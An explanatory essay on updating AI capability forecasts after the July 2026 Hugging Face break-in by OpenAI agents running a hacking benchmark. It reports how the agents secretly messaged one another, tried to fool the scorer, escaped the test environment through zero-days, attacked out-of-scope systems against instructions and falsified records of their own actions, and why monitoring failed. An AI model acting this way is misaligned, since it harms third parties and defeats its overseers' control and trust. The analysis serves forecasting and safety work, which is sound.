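# How much a single real-world AI incident should update capability forecasts

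## Capability forecasts, incidents and the question between them

Forecasters estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when, mostly using evidence from controlled tests. Occasionally an AI system does something striking outside such tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to take actions over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. How far one such event should change forecasters' estimates depends partly on what tests had already shown and partly on exactly what is being forecast.

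### Capability forecasts

A capability forecast estimates the probability that AI will be able to do a stated task, or the date when it will. Capability means what a system can do when someone has set it up well and it tries.

Some capability forecasts give a date for a milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives forecasts of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid 2028, meaning he then thought the milestone was as likely to come before mid 2028 as after it.

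Other forecasts give a probability. In November the same group, the AI Futures Project, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and published it alongside several dates (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Forecasters can also extend a trend line, as Cotra (2026) describes doing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best model on one set of software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would make it 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of the year. Suspecting that growth had recently sped up, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. Within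 weeks a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, measured about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative with ten months still to go.

Forecasts of harm differ from forecasts of capability, although people often quote them together. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. That estimate depends on beliefs about AI's capabilities, but also about who will use it, for what, and with which safeguards.

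A forecaster's prior is the probability they assign before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. The AI Futures Project recently made a large update. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that before 2029 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been under 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all think the milestone will probably arrive during 2027, and they name METR's estimate as the biggest single reason.

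So a single piece of evidence can move a forecast by a year or more. How far it should move the forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In this case, though, the evidence was a deliberate measurement, not an incident.

### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, people can compare scores from different months and forecast the next one. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their predictions with the results.

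| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in published Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple chores on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

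(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.)

This is a good record, with Cybench the clearest miss. The same forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions, which seems right.

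Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of work, and it stops separating models once the best of them approach full marks. A combined index merges scores from several benchmarks into one number per model, which loses detail. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra also led on the mathematics part of the index with 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a forecaster who relied on the overall ranking to find the best model for programming would have picked the wrong one.

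Index points have no everyday meaning, and the time horizon is an attempt to supply one. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, around a thousand runs in all, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One can write the curve as

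P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For 80% success, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the task must be shorter. The difference can be big: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give figures from late 2025 of just over two hours for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%.

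A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for a capable person new to the project, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

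Forecasters use time horizons mainly for their trend. Data METR released in March 2025 showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues were using a current doubling time of four to four and a half months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11 and a four-month doubling time by 64, so a modest disagreement about the rate leads to very different forecasts for 2028.

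Measurement has become harder as models have improved. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May it added a warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

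In November, METR published its next revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added far longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Exponential growth continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. When models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

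That contrast is an example of what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in real use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives a much larger estimate of the gap than most. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work, and at 80% success the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Those multiples show how much performance can drop between a clean task and a messy one, but they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they compare an extrapolation with a different kind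 of task. Tests can also underestimate a model when testers give it too little time, computing power or help.

### Incidents

Nearly all the incidents that matter here involve agents. An ordinary chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. Developers turn the same sort of model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and adding software that feeds the result of each action back to the model so it can choose the next. A person gives the agent a goal in plain language, and it may then take hundreds of steps without further instruction. Its mistakes and unwanted shortcuts can therefore reach other people's computers before anyone has checked its work.

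An incident is an event outside a test's intended bounds in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The definition includes near misses. It also includes an agent that gets out of a test and into somebody else's systems, because nobody intended the test to extend that far. Several other kinds of news resemble incidents and provide different evidence:

- A benchmark result comes from tasks that researchers fixed in advance and can run again. A model that scores well on Cybench has attacked practice targets.
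- In a laboratory demonstration, researchers arrange the conditions so that a behaviour has a good chance of appearing. Contests are similar. Bengio and colleagues mention one in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but the organisers had still chosen the software and the rules.
- A company announcement is a firm's account of its own system, and the firm decides what to publish and when. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work AI now does is an example, and Lifland and colleagues extended it forward to get one of their dates.

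These can overlap, since the public often learns of an incident from the company responsible. It then helps to separate the event from the company's description of it. For the Hugging Face break-in, a brief independent investigation by METR also provides an outside account.

Much of the discussion of incidents concerns computer security, and it often refers to zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. Attackers more often use published flaws, on machines whose owners have not installed the repair. The difference matters to forecasters because an agent can look up a published flaw but generally has to discover a zero-day itself.

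### Three questions that one event raises

Benchmarks are plentiful and repeatable, but their tasks are artificial. A time-horizon measurement draws on about a thousand runs, and anyone who doubts it can ask for more. Incidents are few and vivid, and each happens once, in conditions that nobody designed as a test. But they happen in the real world, so there is no question of whether the result would carry over to it. An agent that breaks into a company's live systems has got past whatever defences were actually there.

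People who react to an incident tend to answer several questions at once, including what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The second question requires comparable observations from at least two dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those times would move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Someone could therefore be badly wrong about what today's models can do and still be nearly right about the pace. An incident that exposes this kind of underestimate calls for a higher estimate of present ability, but perhaps no change in the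 estimated pace.

The third question is what should be done, and no capability forecast settles it. Lifland and colleagues go directly from their new dates to a call for pausing or slowing frontier AI development. That call also depends on other premises, including that companies are not on track to make such systems pursue the intended goals and that China could probably steal the method for training them. A reader might accept the dates but reject these premises, or doubt the dates and still want a slowdown as insurance.

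*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey on when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasters drew different conclusions from the same event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some saw it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and expected governments to step in early. Others thought such restraint would take the place of government action, and expected a restriction later.

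## What an incident is evidence of

An AI system that breaks into a company must be able to do it, but ability alone does not produce a break-in. An incident of this kind needs four things at once:

- Capability: the system can carry out the action.
- Propensity: it is likely to do the thing, given that it can.
- Opportunity: it has the access, time and computing power, and it meets a situation that prompts the action.
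- A failed defence: nothing stops it in time.

One can write the probability of an incident as a product,

P(incident) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(O | C, T) × P(D | C, T, O)

where C means that the system is capable, T that it tends to act, O that it gets the opportunity and D that the defences fail. The bar means "given". A capability forecast estimates only P(C).

An incident shows that all four conditions held at least once, so it raises a forecaster's estimate most for whichever condition they had doubted most. For example, a hypothetical forecaster thinks it 90% likely that AI agents could break into a technology company, but only 20% likely that they would ever try without a human telling them to. After a confirmed break-in of this kind, that forecaster raises their estimate of capability by 10 points and of propensity by 80. A second forecaster, who started with the two numbers reversed,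 raises capability by 80 points and propensity by 10. Both have updated correctly. The common mistake is to update the capability forecast as if all the surprise were about capability.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for practising separating the four, because several organisations have published detailed accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of hacking ability built from 898 real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome-type browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives an agent a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to develop this into an attack that runs unauthorized commands, and prove it worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. In the published design,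 a second AI agent then reads the record of the run and fails any attempt that reached the flag by another route. With two hours per task and safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

Some of the tasks have no solution, because a real flaw may let an attacker crash a program and do nothing else. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*.

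Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block hacking or the standing instructions and automatic reviews its products use. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

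OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents instead found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a check on how they had got the flag, so most of the group's effort went into fooling the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group information.

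Agents used zero-days to get out of the test environment onto the internet, and from there into Hugging Face's live systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions in small trials, which appear in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and it found no changes to its public models. The agents gained nothing in the test, because OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to fool and the flags they already had would have passed.

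Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigation looked almost entirely at 7–13 July and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security damage went or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

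For a capability forecast, the most important limit is how the three investigators read the material. They had far too much to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were summarising. The investigators warn that this may have made the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The totals for agents and messages are probably more reliable than the impression that the attackers were a well-run organisation.

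### How the account changed

The public learned many of these facts late. The main accounts came from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a first statement by OpenAI (2026), a conference talk covered in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and the two reports of 26 August.

| Date | Account | Who did it | Why they attacked Hugging Face |
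|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Autonomous agents running on an unknown model | Unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" | To get the test solutions |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk, reported by Axios | OpenAI's agents, which had been leaving one another messages since May | To look for answers to the test |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | Mostly a research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

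On 16 July the break-in looked like the work of criminals using AI. Hugging Face assumed that the attacker was running either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That would have been evidence of capability but little evidence of propensity, since a person would have chosen the target. OpenAI's admission five days later changed the evidence of capability little but made the evidence of propensity much stronger.

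The description of the main model also changed. In July a "pre-release" model sounded like OpenAI's next product, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* withdraws an earlier guess that it was GPT-6. On 28 July OpenAI said the model was a research prototype. In August it added that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. Anyone who had updated their forecast because they thought the break-in previewed a much larger model should have reversed part of that update.

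The August talk made the event look less like a fluke. OpenAI's researchers traced the agents' messages back to May and described an earlier compromise of the company's own systems. OpenAI fixed the flaw and deleted the messages in early July, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

The last big revision was to the agents' motive. OpenAI had said they were after the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the flags and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, though it agrees that many agents kept going because of the scorer. This barely affects a capability forecast, because the agents broke into the same systems either way. It matters for propensity, because trying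 to hide how one got an answer is worse than looking for a shortcut. Both reports found that the agents were trying to hide this almost entirely from the automated scorer, not from human reviewers.

### Sorting the findings

The strongest capability findings are about discovery and speed. Agents found zero-days in software at both companies and combined them. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level control in several groups of servers. The security company Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, considers the individual techniques familiar from human attacks but finds it notable that agents chose and combined them over a long operation without direction. They did so unreliably, though. Hugging Face found that most of the agents' 17,600 actions achieved nothing (Fortune, 2026).

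The break-in was also the work of a group of agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar capability probably could not have reached some of the group's results, even if it ran for a very long time. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. One reproduced an attack that research-model agents had worked out, and was refused access when it tried to go further. The break-in is therefore weaker evidence about what one copy of a publicly available model could do alone.

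Other findings are evidence of propensity. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope or unethical, and then joined in. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly took part, though a few refused. The agents also showed some signs of caution. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune, every destructive command they sent to its cloud service was a simulated run.

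After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. Those additions don't remove the model's knowledge of hacking, so almost all of the difference must be in propensity. The UK's AI Security Institute also measures propensity separately from success, by counting how often models attempt a forbidden or out-of-scope action in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it tested did so sometimes, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

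Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, called it invalid to conclude, as some people did, that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, does not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models involved any such training. His objection applies more to the research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a finished product with its hacking filters removed.

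The agents had an unusually good opportunity. Before July, no OpenAI model had solved any of a group of 198 tasks among the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more computing power than its customers can buy, and agents with more of it were more likely to find the board. The test environment was not sealed, either. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who pointed out that the agents could connect to a service for downloading software.

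OpenAI's technical report calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That seems too generous, because the same report describes similar behaviour in May on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through the restrictions on them. Ordinary work often includes tasks that turn out to be impossible, though so far it is less common for thousands of agents to have days to work on them.

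Most of the failures of defence were OpenAI's. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that reviewing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, 2026).

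Proper monitoring by OpenAI might have prevented the incident without making the models any less capable. But the models' capability is hard to separate completely from how closely they were watched, because an attacker whom nobody interrupts can fail thousands of times and still succeed. These agents had a whole weekend inside Hugging Face, and with the same skill they might have achieved much less against quicker defenders.

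### The existence proof

Even after all this sorting, one simple argument for a capability update remains. An existence proof is a single genuine case, which shows that something is possible but not how often it happens. Here it runs as follows:

1. Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems.
2. No human did the work.
3. So AI agents are able to break into a real company's live systems.

The evidence suggests that the break-in was real, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who dismissed it as marketing on the grounds that OpenAI benefits when its models look powerful. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. The two companies' records also matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up.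 Hugging Face promotes open-weight models and credited one with helping its investigation, which might bias its account of the defence but gives it little reason to invent a successful attack on itself.

People at OpenAI chose the test, wrote the instructions, launched the agents, paid for the computing and removed the safeguards, but no human chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. The evidence for this comes from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, in which other agents give the assignments.

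One of Platformer's readers objected that a model has no intentions and that the only intent comes from the prompt. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the specified flaw, and following them would not have led to Hugging Face. More importantly, the objection concerns propensity. If the prompt had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, their behaviour would have been much less surprising, but they would still have carried out the attack without a human hacker, so the capability conclusion would stand.

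The conclusion needs the most care, because "AI agents are able to" can cover many different claims. The incident shows that by July 2026 hundreds of cooperating agents could break into one particular company at least once. They ran mostly on one unreleased model and had large computing budgets, few safeguards and several days. The incident doesn't provide a success rate, because there was only one campaign and most of its steps failed. It also doesn't show that the agents could get into a bank, or that an ordinary criminal could afford the attack.

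The incident also shows only that the ability existed by July. It may have existed for months before then without an occasion to appear, and Epoch AI thinks tests had already revealed it. A single incident can settle a forecast about whether something will happen at all. If someone had forecast whether AI agents would break into a company's live systems without human direction by the end of 2026, the answer is now yes, whatever probability they gave. If the question was whether a single agent could do it half the time, the incident raises the probability but leaves plenty of doubt.

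### Worry and safeguards

Much of the early discussion was about how worried to be, which is a different quantity from capability. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* the economist Tyler Cowen listed three updates that a person might make:

- The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, which is a reason to worry more.
- An inferior Chinese model seems to have performed well in defence, which is a reason to worry less.
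- As far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which is also a reason to worry less.

Cowen concluded that the net effect was indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring points.

Astral Codex Ten explains that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs after the attack, not to hold off the attackers. The point about defence therefore rests on a misunderstanding, and the incident doesn't show that a cheaper model can beat a stronger one. But Astral Codex Ten overcorrects in saying that the agents got everything they wanted and then left. Hugging Face's own systems detected the intrusion, which is some good news about detection. Wijk and colleagues also found that the attack faded largely because many agents' runs had ended and the search had produced little of use for fooling the scorer.

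Astral Codex Ten compares the lack of harm to a mild cough that turns out to be the first symptom of cancer. The patient should not conclude that the cancer is mild. It also argues that people already know how much damage hacking can do, so one harmless case adds little. This is right about future harm in general, but the outcome is still some evidence about the propensities of these particular agents, which were pursuing a test score and showed no interest in destroying anything. It gives no reason to lower an estimate of their capability, because they had administrator-level control and could have done far more damage.

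Another objection, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, is that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack in ordinary use. Marcus therefore called the result "kind of an upper bound/proof of concept", obtained under conditions that favored the attack. He still considers the incident a wake-up call, expects safeguards to fail at times, and wants AI development to slow down or pause.

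The objection is sound as a point about the risk from OpenAI's products, as the hundredfold drop that OpenAI later measured supports, but it does not weaken the evidence of ability. A model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test however skilled it is, so anyone who wants to measure the skill has to remove the refusals first. Wang and colleagues did the same when they tested other companies' models for the ExploitGym paper. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, gave OpenAI credit for running such tests, because a company could easily skip them and report that its model had no worrying skills.

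The attack sets a lower bound on what these models could do with that much computing and freedom. It does not set an upper bound, because the agents spent much of their time on a check that did not exist, and many of their runs ended on 12 July while the attack was still going on.

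## How to calculate the size of an update

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, combines a prior with a likelihood ratio to give a posterior. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

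Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The probability that both are true equals P(E) × P(H | E), and it also equals P(H) × P(E | H). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same steps for the case where H is false give

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

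In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A forecaster who works in odds doesn't need P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over every hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, P(E) is usually especially hard to evaluate. The forecaster only has to estimate how much more likely the Hugging Face break-in was under one hypothesis than under the other.

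Alan Turing's Second World War paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015) illustrates the rule with an example whose figures he admitted were inaccurate. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, and two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men. The prior odds that a man died of heart failure are 1 to 4. If he died in bed, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the posterior odds are 2 to 3. The probability has risen from 20% to 40%.

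Under the rule, the vividness of the evidence doesn't affect the size of an update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Astral Codex Ten found this puzzling, because Altman knew the literature on AI risk and should have expected something of the kind. A strong feeling can be a good reason to recheck a prior that one never thought about carefully, but it doesn't increase the likelihood ratio.

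Details of an incident matter only if they are more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The agents' use of zero-days matters to a capability forecast because it makes it less likely that they got in through a system someone had left unsecured. The fact that their victim was an AI company is weak evidence about whether they could have broken in elsewhere.

The rule also requires a hypothesis that is either true or false. Tyler Cowen's three updates in Marginal Revolution were hard to combine partly because "How worried should I be?" is not such a hypothesis.

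### One incident and two hypotheses

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the hypothesis is that current models can break into a defended company unaided, and the evidence is a public incident during a fixed period in which they appear to have done so. Suppose also that the probability of such an incident is 0.10 if the hypothesis is true and 0.005 if it is false.

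The first number, 0.10, is low because ability alone rarely produces an incident, and somebody also has to make the event public. The second number, 0.005, is above zero because a public account can be wrong. A human might have secretly helped, or the company might have had hardly any defences. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.005 = 20.

| | Confident forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
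| Prior probability | 90% | 30% |
| Prior odds | 9 to 1 | 3 to 7 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Posterior odds | 180 to 1 | 60 to 7 |
| Posterior probability | about 99.4% | about 90% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 10,000 situations that look to the doubtful forecaster like the present one. In 3,000 of them the models have the ability, and an incident occurs in 300 of those. In the other 7,000 they lack it, and an apparent incident occurs in 35. So in 300 of the 335 situations with an apparent incident, or about 90%, the models have the ability.

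The evidence is equally strong for both forecasters, but one updates by about 9 percentage points and the other by 60. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to how well someone reasoned. The two forecasts also end up much closer together than they began.

The same incident can also be used to update the probability that AI progress is faster than its earlier trend. If the probability of the incident is 0.12 when progress is faster than trend and 0.08 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5. A forecaster who starts at 30% has prior odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, or about 39%.

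The ratio is small because the incident fits both hypotheses nearly equally well. If models are improving quickly, they gain the ability to cause an incident sooner, which makes one in any given month somewhat more likely. But models improving at the ordinary rate would also have gained that ability eventually, and the date of the first incident depends heavily on when a company runs thousands of agents without watching them closely. Matching one piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 would take more than seven independent pieces with a ratio of 1.5.

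So one incident can nearly settle whether AI can do something while providing little evidence about how fast AI is improving. But for a forecaster who doubted the ability, learning that it exists is some evidence of faster progress. Suppose this forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that models have the ability if progress is fast, and about a 21% chance if it is not. The original figures of 0.10 and 0.005 then imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in favor of fast progress, which raises a 30% probability of fast progress to 47%. This update is larger than the previous one, but still much smaller than the update on ability.

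Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar gap in safety testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If they get a harmful output and can reproduce it, the likelihood ratio for whether the model can produce that output at all is 1 divided by the chance of a false positive, so a 5% chance gives a ratio of 20. The result is much weaker evidence of how often the model does it. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful outputs once in 1,000 attempts with one that does so once in 2,000. A single harmful output in 520 attempts favors the higher rate by a ratio of 1.54, and a single case can never give a ratio above 2 when one rate is double the other. How often and how fast are both matters of degree, and one case is compatible with many answers to either question.

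Forecasters of AI progress seem to treat incidents this way. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published the month after the break-in, moved its dates only slightly earlier. It extrapolated from three measures: AI companies' revenue, time horizons, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

Larger revisions have come from watching models do tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes raising the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, based on how models perform on very large programming tasks. The author calls this a substantial update. Going from 15% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. By comparison, a ratio of 1.5 for one incident looks generous.

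### Evidence that overlaps

A prior should already include everything the forecaster knew before the incident. If tests led someone to put a 90% probability on models being able to hack into companies, they should not count those tests again when they update on the incident.

This is easy to do by accident, because people revisit older evidence after an incident. The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Epoch AI published a list of test results that had already implied such an attack was possible. It also noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend line on its index of hacking ability. Those scores are better evidence than the break-in of how fast capabilities are improving, but they came from tests rather than from the incident.

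Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that progress in hacking is faster than trend, again with illustrative numbers. The test results have a ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 56%. The incident has a ratio of 1.5, which raises it to 66%. The forecaster then reads an article about the incident that describes the same tests, and triples their odds again. They are now at 85%, although the article told them nothing new.

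A subtler mistake is to calculate the incident's ratio without accounting for earlier tests. Once tests have established that models have an ability, an incident that requires it adds little evidence about how quickly they acquired it, so the 1.5 should move closer to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as an outgrowth of "two priced-in facts": AIs had been finding strange ways to cheat on benchmarks for years, and they had recently matched or surpassed the best human hackers. Someone who already accepted both facts had little left to learn about capability, while someone who knew neither could reasonably make a large update, though most of it would be a late response to the tests.

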